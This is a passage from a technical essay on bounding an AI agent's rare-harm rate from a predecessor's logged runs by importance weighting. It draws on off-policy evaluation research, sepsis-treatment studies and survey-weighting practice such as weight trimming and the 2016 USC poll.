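The estimate is especially unreliable for a rare harm that the candidate is much more likely to cause than its predecessor. In the published-password example, the second moment of the weights is only about 11, which suggests that a million logged runs are as informative as about 91,000 live runs. But each harmful run has a weight of 10,000, so for estimating the harm rate, the log is only as informative as about 100 live runs. The estimate is usually zero, but if the log contains one harmful run, the estimate jumps to 1%, ten times the true rate.

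Chatterjee and Diaconis adapt their result to rare events by using only the candidate's behaviour in harmful runs. The sample needed is then roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between that behaviour and the predecessor's ordinary behaviour. For the published password, this is 10 million runs, the number in which we would expect the predecessor to publish one password.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) turn this into an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Restated for harm rates, the estimate's error becomes small relative to the true rate if and only if the weights of the candidate's harmful runs become negligible compared with n × h, the number of harmful runs expected in a live test of the same size. For a million logged runs and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, n × h is 100. In the log-normal example with 1.05 per step, the candidate's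 typical run has a weight of about 130, so the harmful runs' weights would be too large even if those runs were no more unusual than the rest. With 1.01 per step, the typical weight is 2.7 and the log could suffice.

Beh and colleagues also show that the expected number of harmful runs in the log has to grow large, because if it stays at c, the estimate is zero with probability e^(−c). The coding agent's log, with a million runs and none of them harmful, does not meet this requirement.

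### Could a cleverer estimator avoid the growth?

Importance weighting itself might be part of the problem, since better methods exist for some settings. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) studies a single choice among K actions. It compares weighting with a simpler method that averages the recorded outcomes of each action, then combines these averages using the new policy's probabilities. Plain weighting can be arbitrarily worse because its error includes chance variation in how often each action appears in the log. Averaging by action removes this variation once the log contains enough examples of every action.

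They also prove a limit that applies to every estimator, biased or unbiased. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the worst-case mean squared error is at least

¼ × the larger of π_new(B)² × P(log contains no B) and V/n

B is any set of actions, and V is the predecessor's average of W² times the variance of the outcome for the action taken. The B term covers behaviour that the log may have missed entirely. In the published-password example, it gives an error of at least 0.00048, nearly five times the limit of 1 in 10,000. No analysis of the log can have a smaller worst-case error, because the log doesn't show whether the missing behaviour is harmful. The squared weights appear again in the V/n term, this time as a property of the problem itself.

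Li, Munos and Szepesvári extend the limit to longer tasks by treating a whole run as one action, so V contains the squared weights of whole runs. Averaging by action then becomes hopeless, because the log would need repeated examples of every possible run. Their guarantee for averaging includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, and they report that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. They also show that, for at least one new policy, every estimator's worst-case error stays large until the log has more than about √K entries. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 turns has 10^20 possible runs, so √K is 10 billion.

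But plain weighting isn't always wasteful. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) finds that, for single decisions that depend on a context such as a user's request, weighting matches the lower bound under certain conditions.

For tasks with many steps, Jiang and Li prove a limit for all unbiased estimators. They consider problems with the shape of a tree, in which every history is its own situation and no two histories ever lead to the same place. The variance per logged run is at least the sum, over all steps, of the predecessor's average of

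(W up to the previous step)² × (variance of the candidate's chance of eventual harm as the environment gives its next response)

For example, once the agent has deleted the backups, the chance of harm jumps to 1 or falls to 0 depending on whether the user had another copy. If the environment's responses can still change the outcome late in a long run, the bound includes the squared weight of all the earlier steps, so it grows with the length of the run as in the earlier calculation.

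Jiang and Li's own method, which combines weights with a model's predictions, reaches this limit if the predictions are perfect. This part of the variance therefore remains even with a perfect forecast of the chance of harm after every history and action. It comes from not knowing how the environment will respond, and only more data or more knowledge of the environment can reduce it.

The bound does leave some ways out:

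- It applies only to unbiased estimators. A biased one can have a much lower variance, but a certificate then has to allow for the bias.
- If the environment's responses are predictable, the variances in the formula are small and good predictions can remove most of the error.
- If different histories lead to the same situation, the limit is lower. Jiang and Li show that the ratio for the whole history can then give way to the ratio of how often the two agents reach that situation and take that action.

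In the earlier example, two agents differed only in the opening words of their reasoning, and the weights were 1/9 and 9, with a second moment of about 8. If the opening words have no effect on what happens next, both agents reach each later situation equally often, so the ratio of those frequencies is 1. But a language model reads its entire history before each action, so two histories never merge exactly. A developer would have to show that the differences between them don't matter.

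### Sepsis: 25 patients out of 3,855

Medical researchers ran into these problems well before anyone tried to certify language-model agents. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Several research groups trained treatment policies on hospital records by reinforcement learning, then used the same kind of records to estimate whether more patients would survive under those policies.

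Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined how far such estimates can be trusted. They used the records of 19,275 patients, divided into four-hour intervals with 25 possible treatments in each. Each patient's history had at most 20 intervals, and the average was 13. For each of 50 random splits, they trained a policy on 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 20%.

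The learned policy was deterministic, so it always recommended the same treatment for a given condition. A patient's weight was therefore zero unless the doctors had chosen the policy's recommended treatment in every interval. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. If doctors had a 70% chance of agreeing with the policy in each interval, only about 1% of 13-interval histories would match throughout.

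Gottesman and colleagues also tested a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for the patient's condition. This is as close to the doctors' practice as a deterministic policy can be, yet only 167 patients' treatments matched it.

The patients whose treatment matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay has fewer intervals in which the treatment could differ from the policy's choice. The same selection would affect an agent's logs. Short runs keep moderate weights, while most long ones get weights near zero, so a typical weighted estimate mainly reflects short tasks. If harm tends to occur late in long tasks, the estimate will usually understate it.

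Scores could range only from −100 to 100, but the unnormalised methods gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside that range. Self-normalised methods gave plausible numbers, but one ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients who matched that policy were those who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. A later study, *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, makes a similar point and adds that nobody knows the doctors' true treatment probabilities.

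Gottesman and colleagues recommend that researchers always inspect the distribution of the weights and evaluate only policies similar to what doctors already do. They also favour policies that give some probability to several treatments, since fewer patients then have a weight of exactly zero. Language-model agents usually give some probability to several actions already, but this doesn't solve the problem for long runs, because the second moment of the weights still grows.

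Sun and Tang (2025) come close to testing run length directly in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They divided the same 18,377 hospital stays into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. The effective sample size on their validation data reached more than 350 for some policies with eight-hour steps, but only about 80 with one-hour steps, even though they capped the largest weights and blended each policy with the doctors' behaviour. They attribute the drop to the larger number of decision points where the policy can diverge from the doctors. The comparison is imperfect because they also had to re-estimate the doctors' behaviour for each step size.

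Their results also show that choosing the candidate with the highest estimated score can mean choosing the one with the least evidence behind it. Policies with very small effective sample sizes had estimated scores close to 100, which would mean every patient survived, and the scores fell as the effective sample size rose.

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes policies for treating low blood pressure in intensive care. The policies make recommendations only where doctors treated similar patients in several different ways. Their effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for the doctors' current practice. Other recent attempts with the same data had reached a few hundred at most.

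## What has survey sampling learned about extreme weights?

Survey statisticians have dealt with extreme weights for decades. They too use a sample drawn with one set of probabilities to describe a population that follows a different set, and the answers of a few heavily weighted people can determine the result.

### One respondent who stands for many

Suppose a town has 9,000 residents in its centre and 1,000 in outlying villages. Interviewers pick 90 people from the centre and 100 from the villages, so each central resident has a 1 in 100 chance of being picked and each villager a 1 in 10 chance. Each central respondent therefore stands for 100 people and each villager for 10. If 9 of the central respondents and 50 of the villagers have no broadband, the estimated total is 9 × 100 + 50 × 10 = 1,400 people, or 14% of the town. Without these weights, the estimate would be 59 out of 190, or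 31%.

Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, trace this practice to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson gave the general formula. If the population has N people, y_i is a respondent's answer and p_i is that person's chance of being in the sample, then

estimated mean = (1/N) × (y_1/p_1 + … + y_n/p_n)

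Datta and Polson (2026) point out in *Inverse Probability Weighting* that this is importance weighting. Each person makes up a share 1/N of the population and an expected share p_i/n of a sample of n people. Dividing the first share by the second gives a weight of n/(N·p_i), and the plain average of weight times answer is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The sampling plan corresponds to the predecessor and the population to the candidate. The support condition carries over as the requirement that everyone have some chance of selection.

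In practice, a survey weight is a product of up to three factors, while an agent's weight may be a product of thousands. The survey factors are 1/p, an adjustment for people who didn't respond, and an adjustment that makes the sample match known population figures.

### Basu's elephants

An unbiased estimate can be absurd in every sample. Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, imagined a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant who was of average weight three years earlier, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this choice isn't random, so they compromise by giving Sambo a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a 1/4,900 chance.

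Sambo is drawn, and the statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which is Sambo's weight times 100/99. The statistician loses the job at the end of Basu's story. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Basu gives no weights for the animals, so suppose that Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, Jumbo 6 tonnes and the whole herd 200 tonnes. In 99 samples out of 100, the formula puts the herd at 4.04 tonnes, barely more than one elephant. If Jumbo comes up, it gives 29,400 tonnes. The other 49 elephants also average 4 tonnes, so on average they give an estimate of 19,600 tonnes, and the long-run average is right:

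0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200

No choice of elephant gives an estimate close to 200. The estimate is usually far too low, as is an estimate of the candidate's rare harms from a log that contains none of them.

The Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek replied that the estimator works better as a ratio. Datta and Polson give the formula. It uses some other quantity A, related to the one of interest, whose total is already known:

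estimated total = (known total of A) × (sum of y/p) / (sum of A/p)

When only one elephant is drawn, p cancels out of the estimate. Setting A to 1 for every elephant gives the self-normalised average, and the estimate is then 50 times the drawn elephant's weight, which is 200 tonnes for Sambo and 300 for Jumbo. If A is instead each elephant's weight from three years ago, the estimate is the herd's old total multiplied by the ratio of the drawn elephant's current weight to its old weight. This should be close to the herd's current total whichever elephant is drawn.

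Normalising did little to improve the harm-rate estimate in the disk example, and Datta and Polson's simulations show that it helps less as the outcome gets rarer. Each simulated sample had 100 yes-or-no outcomes, with chances of being observed that ranged from 1% to 99%. When about 75% of the true outcomes were "yes", the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's mean squared error was 4.3 times that of Hájek's estimator. The ratio fell to about 2.3 at 50% and 1.6 at 25%. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the two estimators usually have almost the same error.

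### The price of unequal weights

In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish proposed what PracTools' *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* calls the most common formula for the effect of weighting on precision:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / mean weight)²

The fraction in brackets is the coefficient of variation. Suppose 900 respondents have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 6. The mean weight is 1.5 and the standard deviation is also 1.5, so the design effect is 2. The 1,000 interviews give only as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. If the weights average 1, as importance weights do, Kish's formula gives their second moment.

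The formula assumes that answers vary equally in every group. *deffK*, the manual page for a function that computes the measure, calls it inappropriate where unequal weights are more efficient than equal ones. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* gives the example of a business survey in which some industries vary much more than others. Sampling the variable industries more heavily produces unequal weights and a better estimate.

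### One young man in Illinois

During the 2016 US presidential election, a poll by the University of Southern California (USC) and the *Los Angeles Times* repeatedly showed Donald Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton when other major surveys didn't. According to Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, USC recruited a panel of more than 3,000 people, questioned about 400 of them each day, and published a seven-day average.

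*Weighting the Daybreak Poll* (Meijer, 2016) describes a program that adjusted the weights each night until the sample matched the adult citizen population by race, by sex and education, by sex and age, by household size and income, and by vote in 2012. Some groups were small, such as men aged 18 to 21, who made up 3.5% of the population. The team chose not to trim the weights, accepting larger standard errors in return for less bias and a program less likely to fail overnight.

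In October 2016 Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* reported that one member of a poll's panel, a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Trump, was helping to distort national polling averages. *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) quotes the main findings. In some editions of the poll, the man's weight was up to 30 times the average. Cohn wrote that the man alone was enough to lift Trump's support among black voters into double digits.

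A rough calculation shows how the national and subgroup effects arise. With 400 respondents a day, a week's sample has about 2,800, so a weight of 30 is 1.1% of the total weight. Black voters made up 12.8% of the weighted sample, equivalent to about 359 average respondents, so the same man carried about 8% of that group's weight. Even if everyone else had equal weights, his weight would reduce the effective sample size of the whole poll from 2,800 to about 2,150.

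Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, replied that leaving the man out would change the national estimate by less than one percent. Kapteyn also noted that the published margin of error widened whenever the man took part, and that it implied an interval of about 30 percentage points for black voters. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) reported that his effect was often less than a point. It also mentioned a second heavily weighted young black man, who strongly supported Clinton.

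The poll's final figures had Trump winning the popular vote by 3 points, and he lost it by 2. One man's weight can't account for a gap of 5 points. Jill Darling, the survey's director, told Data Skeptic that the panel had too many rural voters, and that correcting this would have put Clinton ahead by nearly her actual margin. Ernie Tedeschi, an economist, had already brought the poll into line with others, also without trimming the weights. He made several changes, chiefly dropping the adjustment for past votes, and admitted that they might have given the right answer by accident.

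The weighting did not include place of residence, so capping the weights could not have corrected for it. The same problem arises when an agent's log omits something that influenced the predecessor, such as a note about a second copy of the backups.

The heavy weight had little effect on the national estimate because the man was only 1% of the sample. A harm rate is more like the estimate for black voters, because it may depend on one or two runs.

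### How agencies trim

The usual argument for trimming is that weighting removes bias but adds variance. According to Elliott's *Model averaging methods for weight trimming*, weighting can add so much variance that the weighted estimate has a larger mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) than an unweighted one.

The simplest rule caps each weight at some multiple of the mean or median weight. Statisticians often divide the excess among the other respondents in proportion to their weights, to keep the total the same. In the disk example, 50 of the 1,000 logged runs delete backups and have a weight of 5 each, while the average weight is 1. A cap at three times the mean cuts those 50 weights to 3 and multiplies the others by 1.13. The estimated harm rate falls from 10.6%, the true figure, to 6.7%.

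The standard error also falls, from 2.2 percentage points to about 1.4, but this doesn't make up for a bias of 3.9 points. In this example, trimming reduces the mean squared error only if the log has fewer than about 200 runs, because a larger log reduces the variance but not the bias from a fixed cap.

One official rule comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren. NCES, the government agency responsible for it, explains that very large weights are especially likely to inflate the variance when they belong to rare or atypical cases. Potter and Zheng (2015), in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, describe the rule in NAEP's 1978 report, which allows no squared weight to exceed ten times the average squared weight:

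largest allowed weight = √(10 × average of W²)

Statisticians reduce any larger weight to this limit, spread the excess over the others, recalculate the limit and repeat until every weight is within it. They repeat the process because a huge weight raises its own limit. In a sample of 1,000, a single pass can leave such a weight at about a tenth of its original size, which may still be enormous. Potter and Zheng report that NAEP now limits student weights to a multiple of the median. They also tested a limit equal to the median plus four or five times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. One extreme weight has almost no effect on either of these limits.

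Frank Potter also proposed ways to let the data choose the cap. One fits a standard curve to the weights and trims those that the curve makes very unlikely, for example the top 1%. Another estimates the mean squared error for each possible cap and chooses the cap with the smallest. If T is the untrimmed estimate and T_c the estimate with cap c, the formula that Chen and colleagues give is

estimated error = (T_c − T)² − var(T) + 2·cov(T, T_c)

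The first term measures how far trimming has moved the estimate. Some of that movement is chance, and the other two terms correct for it and add the trimmed estimate's own variance. The method needs examples of the outcome. If a log contains no harmful runs, the trimmed and untrimmed estimates are both zero, and the estimated error is zero for every cap, so the formula can't be used to choose one.

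Winsorising caps the weight multiplied by the answer, rather than the weight alone. In a business survey, this limits the influence of a firm that has both a large weight and large sales. With a yes-or-no harm label, the product is zero for every harmless run, so winsorising reduces only the weights of harmful runs. It can therefore only lower the estimated harm rate.

Other methods smooth the weights or the answers instead of cutting them off. In 2008 Jean-François Beaumont proposed replacing each weight with a prediction based on the respondent's answers. This removes variation in the weights that is unrelated to the outcome. But it may not change the estimate when the outcome is a single harm label. The 26 harmful runs in the disk example have a total weight of 106. If the label is the only predictor, each of these runs gets their average weight, about 4.1, and the total is still 106.

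In 2000 Michael Elliott and Roderick Little studied models that sort respondents into groups by weight and pull each group's average towards the overall average. In the simplest version, a group of n_h people keeps this share of its own average:

n_h / (n_h + σ²/τ²)

Here σ² is the variance within groups and τ² is the variance between the groups' true averages. If σ²/τ² is 20, the estimate for a group of 500 gives 96% of the weight to that group's own average, and the estimate for a group of 5 gives it 20%.

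Gelman recommends a related method, multilevel regression and poststratification, for the 2016 poll. It predicts how people vote from traits such as age, sex and ethnicity, then weights each group's prediction by its share of the electorate. The young man in Illinois would still have influenced the poll's estimate, but much less.

Smoothing is reasonable for a poll, since young black men's votes are probably at least somewhat related to everyone else's. It may be less reasonable for an agent's log, where a few heavily weighted runs may contain the new behaviour that does harm. Chen and colleagues report that Elliott and Little's simpler models smoothed too much when the weights and the outcome were strongly related. A more flexible version was robust, but improved precision only moderately when the weights didn't matter.

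Datta and Polson found a similar problem with an estimator that ignores the selection probabilities. It had the smallest error of the four estimators they compared when those probabilities were unrelated to the outcome, but it was biased when they were related. Their formula implies a bias of about 5 percentage points in the case they simulated, however large the sample.

### Does trimming work in surveys?

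Potter and Zheng tested four trimming rules on American census data. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 neighbourhoods each from 72,516, giving larger neighbourhoods a higher chance of selection. The average design effect was only 1.35. But one sample included a weight of 12,864, compared with a typical weight of about 73. Its design effect reached 23.8, which means its 1,000 neighbourhoods gave about as much precision as 42 equally weighted ones.

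All four rules reduced the average design effect to about 1.22 and kept bias below 1%. The mean squared error fell for three of the five quantities estimated, but trimming could increase it for quantities more strongly related to the weights, such as the number of residents aged 45 to 64. Small neighbourhoods have large weights and few such residents, so weight times count is fairly stable, and cutting the weights makes it less so.

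Chen and colleagues compared ten estimators in 23 simulated scenarios, with samples of 200 from a population of 20,000. Capping the weights at three times their mean worked well when the weights were unrelated to the outcome. Overall, however, the researchers concluded that trimming is seldom effective for handling outlying values when estimating an average. One of the best performers was a model that uses a flexible curve to predict the outcome from each unit's selection probability. Its intervals were still poor in five scenarios, four of which contained outliers.

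They also sampled 200 schools in Texas and estimated the average number of pupils receiving free lunches. The true average was 325.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 321 | 299 to 343 |
| Hájek | 372 | 334 to 409 |
| Hájek, weights capped at three times the mean | 375 | 338 to 412 |
| Flexible curve | 323 | 300 to 347 |

The survey chose schools in proportion to their enrolment, and larger schools have more free lunches, which suits the Horvitz–Thompson formula very well. Trimming narrowed the Hájek interval by only 3% and moved the estimate slightly further from the true figure, which both intervals missed. Although this is a single sample, it shows that the relationship between weights and outcome can matter more than the size of the largest weight.

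### Trimming a rare harm

Survey statisticians trim a few unusual weights to improve their estimate of an ordinary average. A weight of 30 was large enough to make national news in 2016, and the most extreme weight in Potter and Zheng's 1,000 samples was less than 200 times the typical one. The harmful runs in the published-password example have a weight of 10,000.

Suppose a log of 10 million runs contains one in which the predecessor published a password, and the candidate does so once in 1,000 runs. The logged run gets a weight of 10,000, and the weighted estimate is exactly right, at 10,000/10,000,000 = 0.1%. NAEP's 1978 rule would cut that weight to about 10.5 on the first pass and about 3.2 on the second. The estimated harm rate would fall to about 3 in 10 million, roughly 3,000 times too low. Yet the log would look nearly perfect by the usual measure, the design effect, which would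 improve from 11 to almost exactly 1.

Long runs cause a different problem, because large weights are no longer limited to a few unusual runs. In the earlier example of 200 steps, with a second moment of 1.05 each and roughly log-normal weights, only about 3% of the logged runs have weights above 3, but nearly 90% of the candidate's own runs would. Capping weights at 3 would remove about 80% of the total weight, most of it from runs that represent the candidate's normal behaviour.

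If the developer redistributes that weight, it goes to runs more typical of the predecessor. Chen and colleagues note that a cap equal to the mean weight gives the unweighted average. For an agent, that average is the predecessor's own harm rate, which can't certify the candidate.

Survey rules for choosing a cap also have a different goal. They aim for a low mean squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but underestimates are much more dangerous for a developer deciding whether to release an agent. An upper bound based on a trimmed estimate can still be valid if it allows for the weight removed, but the survey rules don't provide that allowance.

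### Choosing the sample before the weights

The easiest remedy is to design the sample so that extreme weights can't arise. Basu's statistician could have used the old records to give each elephant a chance of selection proportional to how heavy it was three years ago. If the elephants' relative weights haven't changed, Sambo gets a 2% chance and Jumbo 3%. Drawing Sambo gives an estimate for the herd of 4/0.02 = 200 tonnes, and drawing Jumbo gives 6/0.03 = 200 tonnes. The Horvitz–Thompson formula, which gave absurd estimates under the first plan, now gives the correct total whichever elephant is drawn.

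A developer can use this idea to choose which runs in an existing log to label. Suppose the developer can afford to label only about 100 of the 1,000 runs in the disk example carefully. A simple random sample would include only about five deletions, each with a weight five times the average. The developer could instead select each run with a probability equal to one tenth of its importance weight. The expected sample is then 60 runs that ask the user, 15 that clear the cache and 25 that delete backups, matching the candidate's proportions. Dividing each importance weight by the selection probability gives 10 for every labelled run, so all of them count equally. This reduces labelling costs, but it can't add behaviour that the log doesn't contain.

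The developer has to prevent extreme weights in the log before the predecessor produces it. A survey designer can guarantee everyone at least a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so that no respondent stands for more than ten people. A similar minimum for an agent's actions is weaker because it applies to each decision separately. If the predecessor takes every available action at least 10% of the time, the ratio at one decision can't exceed 10, but the ratios multiply, so the weight can still reach 10 billion over ten decisions. Planned exploration, in which the predecessor takes some actions it would otherwise rarely choose, therefore has to limit the weight of the whole run. If that weight can never exceed 10, each logged run is worth at least about a tenth of a live run for estimating the rate of a rare harm.

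## What upper bound on the harm rate can weighted logs support?

Capping weights can only lower an estimate of harm, and a larger log doesn't remove this bias. In the disk example, capping weights at 3 without redistributing the excess gives a harm rate of 6.6%, while the true rate is 10.6%. Adding a margin for sampling error to a capped estimate therefore doesn't give a certified upper bound on the harm rate.

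### Trimming works for good outcomes

The same one-sided error is helpful when the outcome is good and the developer wants a guaranteed minimum, because an underestimate of a policy's average score is still a safe minimum to promise. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this idea to derive a lower bound. High-confidence off-policy evaluation is now the usual name for methods that give a confidence bound on an untried policy's performance, not just an estimate.

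Let R be a run's score, between 0 and 1, and let X be the smaller of W·R and a cap c. With confidence 1 − δ,

expected score ≥ mean of X − √(2·V·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of X. A high cap makes the last term large, and a low cap reduces the mean. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the runs to choose c and compute the bound from the rest, because the guarantee fails if the same runs serve both purposes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the same condition, that the cap must be independent of the runs in the bound.

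The paper tested its bound on 100,000 runs of a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. The average weighted score was 0.191. The largest in the data was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. The paper's bound guaranteed an average score of at least 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the average and the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5.8 million. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance, gave about −130,000. These two bounds are correct but useless, since no score can be below zero.

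Their other test used a simulator trained on data from a large company's website, in which a policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. After 2 million logged runs, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. A live test could have shown the same improvement with tens of thousands of runs at most. In a similar test in Thomas (2015), *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a version with per-decision weights needed only 100,000 logged runs.

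Clicks were also fairly common, at about one visitor in 13. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is much harder to bound, and it needs an upper bound rather than a lower one.

### Counting the lost probability as harm

To get an upper bound, the developer has to add back whatever the cap removed. Let W_c be the smaller of W and c. The candidate's probabilities add up to 1, and the capped weights account for only part of that, namely the predecessor's average of W_c. The remainder belongs to runs that the predecessor produced too rarely or could never produce. The log says little about those runs, so the safe course is to assume that every one of them is harmful:

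h ≤ (predecessor's average of W_c · Y) + (1 − predecessor's average of W_c)

In the disk example with a cap of 3, the average capped weight is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.90, which is 0.10 short of 1. The bound is therefore 6.6% + 10% = 16.6%. It is higher than the true rate of 10.6% because it counts all the lost deletions as harmful, when only 40% of them are.

This kind of bound comes from *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Its version drops the heavily weighted runs instead of capping them. Dropping the deletions in the disk example leaves a weighted harm of 0.6% and a lost probability of 25%, so the bound is 25.6%. The bound is the same if top-p sampling had prevented the predecessor from ever deleting backups. The plain weighted estimate of 0.6% was far too low in that case, but this bound remains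 valid because it doesn't need the support condition.

The Bing study also included a live check. For five weeks the system randomly varied the minimum score that an advertisement needed for a prominent position, and recorded 22 million pages of results. The researchers reweighted these pages to predict the effect of lowering the minimum by 18%. The predictions closely matched the results from a second set of page views that used the lower minimum. The conditions were favourable, because the system drew only one random number per page and the researchers had chosen the range of variation themselves.

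More logs of the same kind will narrow the interval if its width comes from the sampling-error part of the bound, but they won't help much if it comes from lost probability. In that case, the developer needs runs from an agent that behaves more like the candidate.

There is another way to reach the same bound. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call it the mirroring trick and credit it to Thomas and colleagues. The developer scores each run 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, finds a lower bound on the candidate's average score, and subtracts it from 1. With capped weights, this gives

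1 − average of W_c · (1 − Y)

which is the previous formula rearranged. Any method for guaranteeing good performance can therefore also produce a harm bound.

The resulting bound is usually too loose for rare harms. To certify a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer has to show that the average capped weight is above 0.9999, and the log gives only an estimate of that average. If the weights have a second moment of 10, their variance is 9, and the average over a million runs has a standard error of 0.003. The allowance for sampling error is then about 0.005, which is fifty times the rate being certified. For a million runs to be enough, the second moment could be no more than about 1.004. A single choice that the predecessor makes 50% of the time and the candidate 53% of the time would by itself raise the second moment from 1 to nearly that level.

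When the agent makes only one response, the developer can do better by measuring the lost probability directly. The candidate answers the logged requests, and the developer computes the weight of each answer and counts how many weights exceed the cap. None of the answers has to be carried out. If none of 60,000 weights exceeds the cap, the lost probability is at most about 1 in 20,000. This doesn't work for a run of many turns, because the candidate can't continue without the environment's replies.

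### A clean log and a known maximum weight

The best case is one in which no run's weight can exceed some number W_max. Nothing then has to be capped, and no probability is lost. The harm rate is the predecessor's average of W·Y, so it can't be more than W_max times the predecessor's own harm rate. If none of n logged runs was harmful, the rule of three bounds the predecessor's rate at 3/n, and

h ≤ 3·W_max / n

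For the coding agent with a million clean runs and a maximum weight of 10, the bound is 30/1,000,000, or 3 in 100,000. This is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the developer can certify the successor. With the same number of clean runs, the successor would still pass with a maximum weight of up to 33. In general, meeting this limit takes 30,000 × W_max clean runs, which is W_max times as many as a live test would need.

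The maximum weight has to hold for every run the predecessor could have produced. The largest weight in the log cannot be used instead, because the log may contain none of the runs with the highest weights, as in the published-password example.

Without a true maximum, the developer can choose a cap and pay for the lost probability. A clean log then gives

h ≤ 3c/n + lost probability

The earlier example has 200 steps, a second moment of 1.01 per step and roughly log-normal weights. It shows how the two terms trade off for a log of a million clean runs. All figures are per 10,000 runs.

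| Cap | 3c/n | Lost probability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 170 | 170 |
| 100 | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| 225 | 7 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 400 | 12 | 0.6 | 13 |

No cap brings the bound much below 9 in 10,000, which is nine times the limit, and the table assumes that the developer knows the lost probability exactly. Ten million clean runs would lower the best bound to about 1.7 in 10,000, which is still above the limit. These two agents are close by most standards, since their weights have a second moment of only 7.3 over the whole run. To rely on the simple formula, a developer would have to build a maximum weight into the candidate, so that it can never depart too far from its predecessor.

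### When only the second moment is known

Suppose instead that the developer knows only that the second moment of the weights is at most 10. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the averages of the two squares:

(average of W·Y)² ≤ (average of W²) × (average of Y²)

Y is 0 or 1, so Y² is the same as Y, and its average is the predecessor's harm rate, which is at most 3/n. Therefore

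h ≤ √(10 × 3/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0055

This upper bound is 5.5 in 1,000, which is 55 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer would need 3 billion clean runs to bring it down to the limit.

The inequality is not overly conservative here. Suppose the predecessor does harm in 3 runs in a million, and the candidate is about 1,730 times as likely to produce those runs. The second moment is then almost exactly 10, and the candidate's harm rate is 5.2 in 1,000. A log of a million predecessor runs would still have a 5% chance of containing no harmful runs.

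Some recent estimators assume even less. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) assumes only that the weighted reward, raised to some power between 1 and 2, has a bounded average, so the weights can have infinite variance. This is useful for estimating common outcomes, but for a clean log, the calculation under this assumption gives a much weaker result. If the power is 1.5, the bound can't be lower than the cube root of 3/n, which is 1.4% for a million runs.

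### Why zero harm with zero variance proves nothing

In a clean log, every value of W·Y is zero, so the sample mean and variance are both zero. The textbook 95% upper bound, which is the mean plus 1.645 standard errors, is therefore zero as well. The bootstrap estimates how much the mean varies by resampling the data with replacement, but every resample contains only zeros, so its upper bound is also zero.

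Taken literally, both methods certify that the candidate never does harm. They would give the same result for any other candidate, including one that does harm in every run, because each weight is multiplied by zero.

Methods with a real guarantee avoid this by including a term that doesn't depend on the sample variance. In the formula from Thomas and colleagues, this is the last term, 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). The same term works for an upper bound when the maximum weight is known. It allows for a harmful run with a large weight that the log missed, and it is the only term left when every value in the log is zero.

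The table gives the 95% upper bound from each method for a million clean runs. The betting method is explained below.

| Method | What the developer must know | Bound per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three times the maximum weight | Maximum weight of 10 | 0.3 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Maximum weight of 10 | 0.9 |
| Betting, with the stake spread out | Maximum weight of 10 | 1.05 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | Second moment of 10 | 55 |
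| Hoeffding | Maximum weight of 10 | 122 |
| Normal approximation or bootstrap | Nothing | 0 (not valid) |

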